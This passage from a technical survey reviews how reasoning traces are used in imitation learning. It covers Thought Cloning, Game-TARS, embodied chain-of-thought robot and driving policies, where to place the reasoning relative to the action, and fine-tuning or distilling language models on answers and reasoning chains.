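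Hu and Clune first tried switching abruptly from the solver's thoughts to the agent's own partway through training, but the agent began to produce nonsense such as "pickup door door". They succeeded by gradually reducing the share of correct thoughts supplied during training from 100% to 0%, so that the action generator encountered the agent's mistakes a few at a time. On the same mission, the new agent made the same mistake at step 53, but gave up on the blue box at step 131 and went to open a grey door instead. It completed the mission at step 624.

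The fix resembles DAgger in that the learner practises with its own errors. But the situations in training still came from the solver's recordings, so the agent never saw where its wrong thoughts led. Noise deliberately added to the data may have partly made up for this. At each step there was a 1% chance of a random thought followed by up to six random actions, after which the solver presumably continued from wherever it had ended up.

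### Whether it was the thinking that helped

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Hu and Clune used human thoughts. A solver's thoughts are up to date at every step and always use the same words for the same plan, whereas human narration has gaps and varies in wording. Hu and Clune acknowledge that real commentary contains noise, such as requests to subscribe to a channel, and argue that filtering and scale would deal with it. Their own random noise is a mild test of this, because it is unrelated to how hard each decision is, while people are likely to fall silent during the hardest decisions.

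The traces also gave the policy information that the plain clones never received. A plain clone in BabyAI has to infer from the actions whether the solver is exploring or fetching a key, while Thought Cloning's training data states this directly. Hu and Clune reply that their method is meant to use this neglected source of data. That reply is reasonable for someone deciding what to record, but it leaves open whether language contributed to the benefit. A numerical code for the solver's current subgoal would carry much the same information, and the sweeping robots improved with only a pair of coordinates.

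Neither team compared correct traces with swapped ones. This comparison matters more in BabyAI than in the mazes, where a wrong snapshot would make the next one impossible to compute.

### Attempts with real human narration

Hu and Clune expected Thought Cloning to work best when trained on vast collections of people thinking aloud while acting. Probably the closest attempt at this is *Game-TARS* (2025), a game-playing agent from ByteDance's Seed team. It trained on more than 500 billion tokens, about 127 billion of which came from people who played roughly 500 games and described their thoughts at three or more key moments a minute. Software transcribed the speech, a language model cleaned it up, and the team then matched each thought to the later action it fitted best.

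In the recordings, the logged key presses lagged slightly behind the video, so a frame could already show the result of an action the policy was supposed to choose. This is the brake light problem again. The team corrected the lag by comparing the logged mouse movements with the cursor's position on the screen.

The human thoughts were often too abstract to determine the next action, and some players stopped playing while they talked, so much of the text was paired with inaction. In a later stage of training, the team therefore looked for steps where the model failed to predict the player's action without thinking. The model wrote candidate thoughts for those steps, and the team kept only the ones that led it to the action the player had taken.

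*UI-TARS* (2025), the same team's earlier work on computer use, applied a similar filter to avoid thoughts that merely justify a known action, though a bad thought can still lead to the right action by luck.

The team compared three versions of Game-TARS that differed in how often they wrote thoughts while playing. In the racing game, a lower time is better.

| | Never | At every step | At selected steps |
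|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft, success rate | 55% | 45% | 63% |
| Doom, reward | 13.2 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| Racing game, time | 12.4 s | 11.3 s | 9.3 s |
| 2048 (number puzzle), score | 445 | 986 | 924 |
| Average tokens per step | 22 | 68 | 37 |

Thinking more than doubled the score in the number puzzle, but it lowered the reward in Doom, a fast shooting game. When the agent wrote a thought at every step, it sometimes wrongly concluded that it had reached a goal and stopped too early. Thinking only at selected steps was the best compromise. Thoughts also served as memory, because the agent could keep them after discarding the images they referred to, and so retain a record of more than 2,000 steps.

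These results don't show how much the human narration contributed, because the team did not train a version on the same recordings with the speech removed. They mixed all the data together after finding that adding each kind in a separate stage gave worse results. Adding 200 billion tokens from other games raised success in Minecraft from 42% to 65%, but those tokens probably included much of the narrated play, so the benefit of the thoughts can't be separated from the benefit of the variety.

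The team also made an improvement unrelated to thought. More than 90% of the recorded actions repeated the one before, so they halved an action's weight in the loss each time it was repeated. Overall prediction accuracy fell from 59% to 47%, but accuracy on steps where the predicted action changed rose from 12% to 39%, and success in combat tasks rose from 14.5% to 22.2%.

A year later, *Player-1* (2026) trained on recorded human play without narration. It keeps people's actions unchanged, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash writes the goals and reasons afterwards. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) objects that Thought Cloning needs an annotation of actual human thought at every step, and proposes a model of inner speech that can be learned without such annotations.

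For *EgoTL*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 50 volunteers wear cameras and say each step aloud before doing it. The recordings cover 400 episodes of household tasks, such as fetching milk from the fridge. To capture changes of plan, the researchers also had the volunteers put an obstacle in their own way, such as a bag in front of the fridge door, so the surprises in these recordings are staged.

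Training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,200 questions and answers from the recordings raised its average score on multiple-choice questions from 47% to 68%. The best of the other models tested, which was over five times as large, scored 58%. But the trained model had been trained on the same kind of questions as those in the test, and the study did not compare it with a model trained on such questions without the spoken thoughts. Its score for estimating walking distances also rose, from 20% to 39%, although those distances came from software that reconstructed the camera's path, not from anything the volunteers said. Training on the question format may therefore explain part of the other gains too. The model only answered questions and did not carry out any tasks.

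In *NARRATE*, Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected explanations of driving decisions from 35 experienced drivers and instructors on a 14.5 km route through Brisbane. The drivers explained some decisions in the car, right after the manoeuvre, and others after the drive, while watching the video. The explanations given in the car were shorter, with a median of 13 words compared with 19. The dataset has 2,050 annotated events, far fewer than the million trajectories in BabyAI.

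This collection is unusual because it includes manoeuvres that a driver might have been expected to make but didn't, such as slowing down. In the school street example, an explanation of why the driver kept to 50 km/h past an empty school would help to separate her possible reasons. The dataset's own tests cover only recognising the situation or action from an explanation and generating new explanations. Nobody has yet reported using it to train a driving policy.

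The closest human equivalent to Hu and Clune's solver-generated data comes from *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026), in which 64 people thought aloud while playing 25 puzzle games whose rules and goals they had to discover. The dataset contains 144 successful games with 136,876 actions, each matched to what the player was saying at the time. It also includes mistakes and how people recovered from them, which Thought Cloning lacked until teacher forcing was phased out. For example, players stated 15 firm but wrong conclusions about how a game worked, and later corrected 11 of them.

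These thoughts look quite different from a solver's. In half of the games, the player described a rule only roughly, such as saying that an enemy followed them without mentioning its delay. Players also often explored without a particular hypothesis. A policy that copied such thoughts would have to fill in the missing details before it could act on them. The study analyses how people learn and doesn't train an agent on the recordings, so it is still unknown whether a policy could use this kind of thinking.

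## Where to place the reasoning in a robot or driving policy

Writing a thought before every action made Game-TARS worse at a fast shooting game, and robots and cars often have to act quickly too. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in a second, so even an engineer with good thought traces has to decide whether the policy should write a thought before acting, after acting, or only during training.

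### The three placements and their cost in time

With o for the observation, z for the trace and a for the action, as before, a policy that reasons first learns

π(z, a | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

A policy that acts first and explains afterwards learns

π(a, z | o) = π(a | o) · π(z | a, o)

If the traces serve only for training, the finished policy is just π(a | o), like a behavioural clone. One way to get there is reasoning dropout, which leaves out traces at random. The loss for each training example is

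with the trace: −log π(z | o) − log π(a | z, o)

without it: −log π(a | o)

One network learns both, so an engineer can switch the written reasoning on or off later.

The two products above describe the same joint probability of trace and action, so a perfect learner would act the same way whichever it produced first. For real networks, which are imperfect, the order matters. Reasoning first lets a network build on its own intermediate results, as procedure cloning does when it searches a maze, but mistakes in the trace can then carry over into the action.

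Reasoning first is also slower, because these models generate one token at a time. If the trace has N_z tokens and the action has N_a, acting first shortens the wait for the action by a factor of

(N_z + N_a) / N_a = 1 + N_z / N_a

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, calculate this factor for two systems at the carmaker Li Auto. The driving system's reasoning traces average 130 tokens and a driving command takes 3, so the factor is about 44. For a robot arm, with 172 tokens of reasoning and 7 of action, it is about 26. The real saving is smaller because the formula leaves out the time a model needs to read the camera image.

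### Embodied chain of thought

The best-known version of reasoning first for robots comes from Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They started from OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that maps an image and an instruction directly to an action, and trained it to write the following before each action:

1. the task in its own words
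2. a plan
3. the current subtask, with a short reason
4. the next movement, such as "move left", with a short reason
5. the position of the gripper in the image
6. the names and positions of the objects in view

Software produced all the labels. Object detectors found the objects and the gripper. A program chose one of 729 movement phrases based on where the arm went over the next four time steps, so the movement label roughly summarises the actions that the policy is about to predict. Google's Gemini 1.0 then wrote the plan, the subtasks and the short reasons. Labelling more than 2.5 million time steps took seven days.

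Zawalski and colleagues ran 314 trials per policy on a real arm, including tasks with new objects, new instructions and unfamiliar spatial relations. From the usual camera position, OpenVLA succeeded 44% of the time without reasoning and 66% with it. From a new camera position, the figures were 30% and 64%. Reasoning raised the average success rate across the two positions by 28 points, with no additional demonstrations. A version that reasoned only about subtasks reached 48% from both positions, so more than half of the gain came from reasoning about movements, positions and objects.

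Reasoning did not help in every test. With the camera in its usual position, the plain policy put a mushroom in a tall cup 80% of the time, while the reasoning policy succeeded only 30% of the time.

The reasoning trace raised the number of tokens per step from 7 to 350. Zawalski and colleagues reused the higher-level parts of the trace for five steps, which made the policy 24% faster without lowering its success rate in a small test. Running two copies, one to update the plan while the other acted, made it 40% faster but needed twice the computing power.

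Reasoning before acting also lets a person intervene. On three hard tasks, the policy succeeded 32% of the time by itself. Success rose by 48 percentage points when an operator could interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall", and ChatGPT rewrote the policy's written reasoning to match. Policies without written reasoning gained less from the same remarks.

### Why the traces helped

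In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) tested three explanations for the improvement. Learning to write traces might give the network better internal representations of the scene. The traces might provide an easier curriculum, in which the network learns to turn a stated movement into an action before it learns to choose an action from the image alone. Or the extra tokens might help by giving the network more computation.

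They trained a separate policy for each variant on the same demonstrations. In pre-training, the network learns to write traces before it learns to act. In co-training, it learns both at once from separate examples. In scaffolding, it reads correct traces during part of its training but never has to write them. To test extra computation, they give the policy "thinking tokens" that carry no information.

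The table gives success rates on Libero-90, each based on 4,500 trials. Chen and colleagues also made two harder versions of the benchmark. In one, they moved at least one object outside the area where it had started in the demonstrations. In the other, they did the same and added one or two irrelevant objects.

| Policy | Original tasks (%) | Objects moved (%) | Moved, with extra objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
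| Writes reasoning before acting | 90.8 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| Reasoning dropout | 89.4 | 70.8 | 69.1 |
| Pre-training on traces | 87.1 | 67.6 | 63.9 |
| Co-training | 84.2 | 63.1 | 60.5 |
| Scaffolding | 84.1 | 65.4 | 61.3 |
| No reasoning | 82.0 | 61.4 | 58.9 |
| 200 empty tokens | 79.8 | 56.8 | 54.4 |

The dropout policy did about as well as the policy that reasoned before every action, even though it wrote no traces during these tests. Training a policy to write traces separately (co-training) or to read them (scaffolding) helped much less. Dropout combines the two, because the network learns to write a trace and to base an action on it. Co-training resembles the side task in procedure cloning, which also helped only a little.

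Adding 100, 200 or 300 empty tokens made the policy worse, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain on these tasks, though it could still matter on others. An empty token doesn't let the network write down a result and continue from it, which searching a maze requires.

Moving the objects lowered performance by 20.6 points for the policy without reasoning and by 20.0 points for the policy with full reasoning. Reasoning raised performance by about 9 points in all three versions of the test, but it did not make the policy noticeably less brittle when objects were moved.

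Writing the reasoning out mattered more on a real arm than in Libero-90. Over 444 trials, the policy that reasoned before acting succeeded 77.5% of the time, compared with 69.4% for pre-training, 60.4% for dropout and 50.5% for no reasoning. Chen and colleagues suspect that the traces in Libero-90 vary so little that a network can memorise them, whereas the real demonstrations cover thousands of tasks. The dropout policy, which acts without writing out its reasoning, picked up the wrong object or hit an obstacle more often than the reasoning policy. It succeeded 22% of the time when reaching for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, compared with 67% for the reasoning policy. But the pre-training and dropout policies succeeded every time at moving one object to the left or right of another, while the reasoning policy succeeded 75% of the time.

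Chen and colleagues describe their policies that use reasoning only in training as about three times as fast as the policy that also reasons while acting, at 3.5 or more actions a second instead of 1 to 1.2. But the reasoning policy had the advantage of running in an optimised form on a data-centre chip. On the consumer graphics card used for the faster policies, it produced only 0.3 to 0.5 actions a second, so the like-for-like difference is closer to tenfold.

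### Useful fields and noisy labels

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), by researchers at Xiaomi Robotics, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, studies traces on a much larger scale, with 978,743 labelled robot trajectories, or about 2,600 hours of data. The team also used VLABench, a difficult set of simulated tasks, to test which fields of a trace are worth including for a policy that reasons before acting.

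The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with a policy without traces. The last two columns are for policies first trained on Bridge, the set of real demonstrations that Zawalski and colleagues used. A point trajectory is the path the gripper will take across the image.

| Fields in the trace | No pretraining | Bridge pretraining | Bridge pretraining with dropout |
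|---|---|---|---|
| None (success rate) | 19.0% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Movement | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Point trajectory | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
| Object positions | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Subtask, movement and point trajectory | +7.4 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
| All eight fields | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Only two fields helped when used alone, and both are close to a rough draft of the action. Plans, subtasks and explanations used alone slightly lowered success, although adding an explanation to the movement raised the gain from 4.1 to 5.2 points. R&B-EnCoRe, the filter by Ganai and colleagues, also mostly kept fields close to the action. However, these tasks don't test the value of information like the driver's remark about the children. The robot's instruction already states what the person wants, so repeating the goal may add nothing,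 whereas a driver's purpose isn't clear from a recording of her driving.

The large losses in the middle column come from noisy labels. In simulation, the team could compute object positions almost exactly. For the Bridge recordings it relied on detectors, whose boxes shift between nearly identical frames, so the network had to learn different answers for the same scene. Dropout removed most of these losses, but after pretraining, using the three more reliable fields still worked better than using all eight.

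Without pretraining, a policy with full traces succeeded on 38.0% of familiar VLABench tasks. Pretraining on one labelled dataset raised this by 1 point, but pretraining on four lowered it by 3.6 points. The team attributes the drop to errors compounding within the output, since each action token depends on a long trace that may already contain mistakes. But every policy in this comparison trained on traces, so the drop could also come from mixing in recordings of other robots.

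The team's own model, ERVLA, acts without first writing a trace. Its language model trains on the traces with dropout, and a second network turns the language model's internal states into continuous movements. With this design, success kept rising as the team added labelled data. On Libero-Plus, which varies conditions such as camera angle, lighting and layout, ERVLA succeeded 86.9% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without traces.

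However, the traces helped only when they were well connected to the actions. During training, ERVLA's language model also has to propose several possible actions and estimate how good each one is. Without this extra task, success fell to 61.9%, lower than without the traces.

On real robots, ERVLA did about as well as π0.5, a strong model that also trained on reasoning data, when instructions named the object directly (96% and 97%). With indirect instructions, such as "put away the object that is not a fruit", ERVLA succeeded 42% of the time and π0.5 31%. The embodied chain-of-thought policy succeeded 60% of the time with direct instructions and 10% with indirect ones. Each task had five trials, so only the larger differences are meaningful.

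### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

Lin and colleagues trained policies to give the action before the explanation, an order they call decide-then-explain. They tested it with OpenVLA on Libero-90, using the traces from Chen and colleagues. The success rate was 62.0% without reasoning, 67.1% with reasoning first and 69.2% with the explanation last.

These figures call for some caution because Lin and colleagues took the 62.0% from an earlier project instead of training that policy themselves. They also excluded attempts in which the arm never moved, which are failures. If the earlier project counted such attempts, part of the improvement comes from the difference in scoring.

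The main experiments use data from Li Auto's cars. In one task, the car must navigate an underground car park using signs and arrows. The score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both wrong and missed answers. In another task, the car plans a short path to a target, and the score is the average distance from the correct path.

| Policy | Navigation F1 | Path error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 73.49 | 1.82 |
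| Reasoning first | 72.14 | 1.83 |
| Reasoning first, with better traces | 73.85 | 1.74 |
| Explanation last | 74.50 | 1.80 |

The better traces are about 42% shorter because they leave out irrelevant details and general safety advice. With them, reasoning first slightly improved performance instead of slightly reducing it. In path planning, the policy that reasons first using these traces beat the policy that explains last by a larger margin than the latter beat the policy without reasoning. Lin and colleagues still recommend explaining last because good traces are expensive, but they report no policy that explains last and was trained on the better traces.

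The effect also depended on how capable the model was. At an early stage of training, before the model had learned anything specific to driving, putting the reasoning first raised its F1 score from 63.73 to 68.89. At two later stages, it lowered the score by about 1.3 points. Lin and colleagues think that writing out the scene helps a model that perceives it poorly, but interferes once perception is good.

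They then tested whether the reasoning-first policy used its trace. When they replaced every trace with one that concluded "turn right", the F1 score fell from 72.14 to 11.84. When they kept the policy's own traces but reversed the direction words, the score fell to 16.80. They conclude that the policy follows the reasoning and isn't merely matching words.

The tests show that the action depends on the trace, but they don't rule out copying. The original traces end by stating the decision, so a policy that just repeated the last direction it read would fail both tests. One altered trace cites a left-turn sign and then concludes that the car should turn right. A wrong trace harmed path planning much less, raising the error from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

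By contrast, the driving models in *CausalDriveBench* produced paths that barely depended on the written reasons. The study attributes this to the models producing language and path in parallel. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving systems, describes other models that produce text and path from shared visual features without an explicit link between them.

It is harder to establish whether the order itself matters, because a policy that reasons before deciding also trains differently from one that explains its decision afterwards. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and announce a test in which a policy trained to reason first has to decide first, but their tables don't report the result. Their best evidence comes from a network trained on an equal mixture of both orders, which scored 71.71 when it reasoned first and 74.04 when it decided first. The weights were the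 same, so the difference must come from the order at run time, at least for this network and these traces.

### Two conditions for reasoning first

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) are more favourable to reasoning before acting. They argue in *DeepThinkVLA* that it works if the policy generates words and actions by different methods and reinforcement learning then ties the reasoning to success at the task.

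For the condition on generation, the researchers started with π0-FAST, which produces actions one token at a time and succeeds on 85.5% of tasks in Libero. Adding written reasoning to the same stream of tokens lowered the success rate to 81.3% and made the model take four times as long. Their own model writes the reasoning word by word, then predicts ten actions (70 numbers) in a single pass. It succeeded on 96.8% of tasks and took 1.4 times as long as π0-FAST.

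Only a small part of this improvement comes from reasoning before acting. The new design reached 92.7% when trained without traces, and 96.4% when trained with traces but run with placeholders in their place. So of the 11.3 points gained over π0-FAST, about 7 came with the new design, nearly 4 from training on traces, and less than half a point from writing traces at run time. This agrees well with what Chen and colleagues found on simulated tasks.

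In the reinforcement learning condition, the policy practised in simulation and received a reward for completing the task, plus a small one for keeping to the format. Yin and colleagues then restricted the simulated arm's joints, so that the same plan required different movements. "Hidden" means that placeholders replaced the reasoning.

| Policy | Normal arm (%) | Restricted joints (%) | Drop (points) |
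|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, no reasoning | 85.5 | 53.9 | 31.6 |
| Imitation only, reasoning written | 96.8 | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Imitation only, reasoning hidden | 96.4 | 60.5 | 35.9 |
| With reinforcement learning, reasoning written | 97.0 | 72.6 | 24.4 |
| With reinforcement learning, reasoning hidden | 96.5 | 68.8 | 27.7 |

With restricted joints, hiding the reasoning lowered the policy's performance by 4.3 points before reinforcement learning and 3.8 points after it. This suggests that the reasoning helped the imitation-only policy adapt to the change. Yin and colleagues conclude that it played no part, because that policy lost as much performance as π0-FAST. Reinforcement learning made the policy more robust whether or not it wrote out any reasoning, so these results don't show that the training made the reasoning more useful.

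The experiment supports writing out the reasoning in unfamiliar conditions, where it added about 4 points, compared with less than 1 in familiar conditions. But a policy that reads its own reasoning can also be misled by it. When random text replaced the reasoning, average success on the normal arm fell to 85.1%, and success on one group of tasks fell from 96.8% to 60.2%.

Reinforcement learning also barely changed the success rate under new camera angles, lighting or wording, which was 79.0% before it and 79.1% after. Yin and colleagues used it only in simulation, because trial and error on a physical robot would be unsafe. Their physical robot, trained by imitation alone, succeeded in 45% of 60 trials.

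### Choosing a placement

For a controller that has to react quickly on tasks similar to its training data, the evidence favours using traces only in training. Reasoning dropout is the most flexible way to do this, since the same network can still write its reasoning when there is time. When tasks vary widely, Chen and colleagues recommend pre-training on traces instead. Pre-training takes more training steps, but the traces and actions can come from different recordings, which helps if only some of the data have traces.

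Reasoning before acting makes more sense when the robot can wait and the scenes or objects are likely to be new. It also suits a base model with weak perception, and any system in which a person must be able to check or correct the plan before the robot moves. The reasoning trace should be short and lead towards the action. *CoTinyVLA* (2026), for example, writes a plan once per task, and before each chunk of actions it fills in only the current phase, the gripper's state and the next action.

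Another compromise is to run reasoning and control at different speeds. In Ling, Lian and colleagues' *Guide, Think, Act* (2026), a slow model writes the reasoning and a fast network keeps acting on the latest version. A person can guide the slow model by marking a point, box or path on the camera image. But the reasoning may be out of date when the fast network uses it. If a child steps into the road just after an update, the network has to respond to the camera image even though the stored reasoning describes an empty road.

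Generating the explanation after the action suits a system that needs a readable log but has to act before one could be written. The explanation can't prevent a bad action, because the policy has already chosen it. It may also be only a plausible guess, like the reasons people gave in Nisbett and Wilson's study, so engineers should test it before treating it as evidence of what caused the action.

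In tasks that depend on memory, the policy needs its notes later even if it doesn't need them for the current action. *TacitVLA* (2026) writes these notes while the robot is carrying out the action. *Latent Reasoning VLA* (2026) also saves time, by replacing written reasoning with internal numerical states. The policy still does some intermediate computation before acting, but Ling and colleagues warn that such designs can make the reasoning harder to inspect and control.

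An engineer who is unsure which order to use can train one network on a mixture of orderings, as Lin and colleagues did, and compare them on the intended task. The comparison should include changed conditions as well as familiar ones, because both Chen and colleagues and Yin and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning helped much less on familiar simulated tasks.

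## Copying answers, reasoning and reasons in language models

Unlike a robot, which reasons in text but acts by moving, a language model produces only text. An engineer can therefore use the same method to train one model to copy another's answers, the reasoning that led to them, or the reasons it gives for its behaviour.

### Fine-tuning as behaviour cloning

A language model writes one token at a time. The situation is all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues a model's training on chosen examples, such as questions with someone else's answers. For a question x and an answer y of T tokens, it minimises

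L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), summed from t = 1 to T

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the behaviour cloning loss, with text in place of camera images. The loss doesn't depend on whether the writer is right. If the answer begins "The capital of Australia is" and the model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" equal probabilities, the loss is the same whichever of the two the writer put next. SFT also uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from the writer's earlier words.

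Unlike the driving networks, a language model has already been trained to imitate many writers before anyone fine-tunes it, because pretraining uses the same loss on an enormous range of text. A few examples can therefore bring out an ability that they could not have taught from scratch.

### Imitating ChatGPT's answers

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers estimated that their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*.

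"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" reports fine-tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Most of this output came from conversations users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

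On benchmarks, however, training on the broad imitation data did not improve factual knowledge, coding or problem solving, and sometimes made the models worse. The researchers also built a narrow dataset by having ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers, similar to those in the Natural Questions benchmark. The table gives scores on that benchmark, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Model | No imitation | Broad imitation | Narrow imitation |
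|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts where ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the imitator 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 rated 98% of the imitator's answers as authoritative in tone, the same share as ChatGPT's. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning methods, the imitator wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT had, but its answer was completely wrong. Crowd workers without specialist knowledge could easily miss such errors.

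Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly helps it use them. Larger base models improved the scores much more than extra imitation data did. They also warn that copying a better-informed model may teach the imitator to guess. If the imitator lacks the fact behind one of ChatGPT's confident answers, it can copy only the confident style.

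The study didn't test whether copying fails without the underlying thought, though it is sometimes taken as evidence of that. None of the models trained on reasoning collected for the purpose, and recalling who sang a song takes little reasoning. The success of the narrow dataset suggests that coverage was a large part of the problem.

Within weeks, Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft published *Orca* (2023), which did copy explanations. They told ChatGPT and GPT-4 to justify their answers, for example by reasoning step by step, and trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the results. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it scored about as high as ChatGPT and more than twice as high as Vicuna. But Orca trained on about 6 million responses and Vicuna on about 70,000 conversations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the explanations.

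### Copying reasoning from stronger models

In late 2024, developers began releasing reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. These chains include false starts, checks and changes of approach. Training weaker models on a stronger model's chains, a form of distillation, has worked much better than training them on ChatGPT's answers did.

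For small models, training on copied reasoning chains (distillation) can even work better than reinforcement learning (RL), the method that produced the chains. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as both cheaper and notably more effective at getting small models to reason. This is partly because RL has nothing to reinforce until the model finds a correct answer by itself, whereas a copied chain always contains one.

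*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examines which problems a model can solve when given many attempts. It compares a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with two versions of it, one trained by reinforcement learning (RL) and one distilled from R1. The RL-trained model solved only problems that the original could already solve, while the distilled model also solved some that the original could not. On this evidence, copying can add ways of reasoning that a small model would not have developed on its own.

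Distilled models may not learn to reason for themselves. *RLKD* (2025) cites studies in which they imitate their teachers rigidly instead. It attributes this to token-by-token copying, which treats the teacher's trace as a single string of words and ignores the choices between alternatives that produced it. It proposes rewarding the student when the structure of its reasoning matches the teacher's, even if the wording differs.

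### Human-written and model-written reasoning

If traces from a model work so well, traces from people might too. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, compared the two on the same 50 competition problems. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, attempted each problem 512 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution. The human solutions were written by volunteers who had competed in mathematics and were now students, professors and engineers. The researchers asked them to record their thinking in great detail and not to imitate the style of a reasoning model.

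They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, which had not been trained to reason at length, on each set and tested the resulting models on 256 harder problems from recent competitions. "One attempt" is the average accuracy of single answers, and "majority" is the accuracy of the most common of 64 answers.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-32B | Examples | One attempt (%) | Majority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ's traces | 50 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
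| QwQ's traces | 20 | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| Solutions by a model without long reasoning | 4,953 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| Human solutions, first version | 50 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Human solutions, fourth version | 50 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Fourth version, edited by a model | 50 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| None, but 20 of QwQ's traces in the prompt | – | 5.4 | 13.3 |

Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a larger mathematics model without long reasoning, scored 11.7% and 16.1%. The smaller model beat it after training on only twenty traces from QwQ. When trained on the human solutions instead, the smaller model scored well below the larger one on single attempts, although these solutions were nearly as long as QwQ's traces.

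The team revised the human solutions three times. The second version divided them into labelled phases, including one that began "But wait..." to mark an obstacle. The third added simple special cases, a technique the volunteers used with their own students. The fourth put the steps in the order someone might have discovered them. None of these changes raised the score above the first version's.

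Du and colleagues suspect that the writers' styles varied too much for the model to learn from so few examples. Consistent with this, accuracy on single attempts more than doubled when a language model rewrote the fourth version, even though the solutions shrank from about 3,200 tokens to 1,400. However, the rewritten solutions were similar in length to the ordinary model's and worked no better.

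Another likely problem is that the volunteers wrote their solutions after they had found the answers. Du and colleagues noticed that such solutions tend to state a conclusion before the steps that led to it, which hides how the writer found it. Rearranging the steps can't restore ideas that the writer tried and forgot. By Ericsson and Simon's standard, these solutions are reconstructions, so the experiment didn't test how well 50 transcripts of people thinking aloud would have worked.

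QwQ's traces also had an advantage unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. QwQ and the model being trained both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the traces were probably close to text that the trained model could already produce, while human solutions would have required it to change more. Training on traces from an unrelated reasoning model would help show how much this matters.

Adding outward signs of reflection to weaker data didn't help. The team had an ordinary model write solutions in the style of someone thinking aloud, with remarks such as "Hmm, let me see...", and then had it insert checks and mistaken attempts. A model trained on thousands of these solutions did not clearly outperform the larger mathematics model. Conversely, removing the ten most common thinking-aloud phrases from QwQ's traces made little difference, and training on traces that ended in a wrong answer worked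 as well as training on correct ones.

Twenty examples contain very little mathematics, so they probably brought out an ability the model already had. The same traces did not work on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model. These results fit Gudibande and colleagues' view of fine-tuning better than they fit the finding that distillation extends what a model can solve. Both may be right, since R1's distilled models were trained on far more than 20 traces.

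### Imitation and reinforcement learning on changed tasks

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on tasks whose rules changed after training. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from the values of four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task based on real streets, the model trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and was tested with "left" and "right". The prompt always stated the current rule.

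All the models started from Llama-3.2-Vision-11B after a first round of SFT. One copy then received more SFT, and another received RL with the same amount of computation. The table gives accuracy under the new rule, measured per game for the cards and per step for navigation.

| Task | Starting model (%) | More SFT (%) | RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
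| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The pattern was the same when the appearance of the task changed. Training on black cards raised success on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL, but lowered it from 23.6% to 13.7% with SFT. Training on routes in New York raised success in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL, but lowered it from 16.7% to 11.1% with SFT.

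The score probably dropped from 80.8% to 1.3% because the model had learned to answer with compass directions whatever the prompt required. The drop is too large to be a loss of navigational skill. The training prompts had always stated the same rule, so the model could reach a low training loss without using it. The recordings of the driver outside the school lack variation in the same way.

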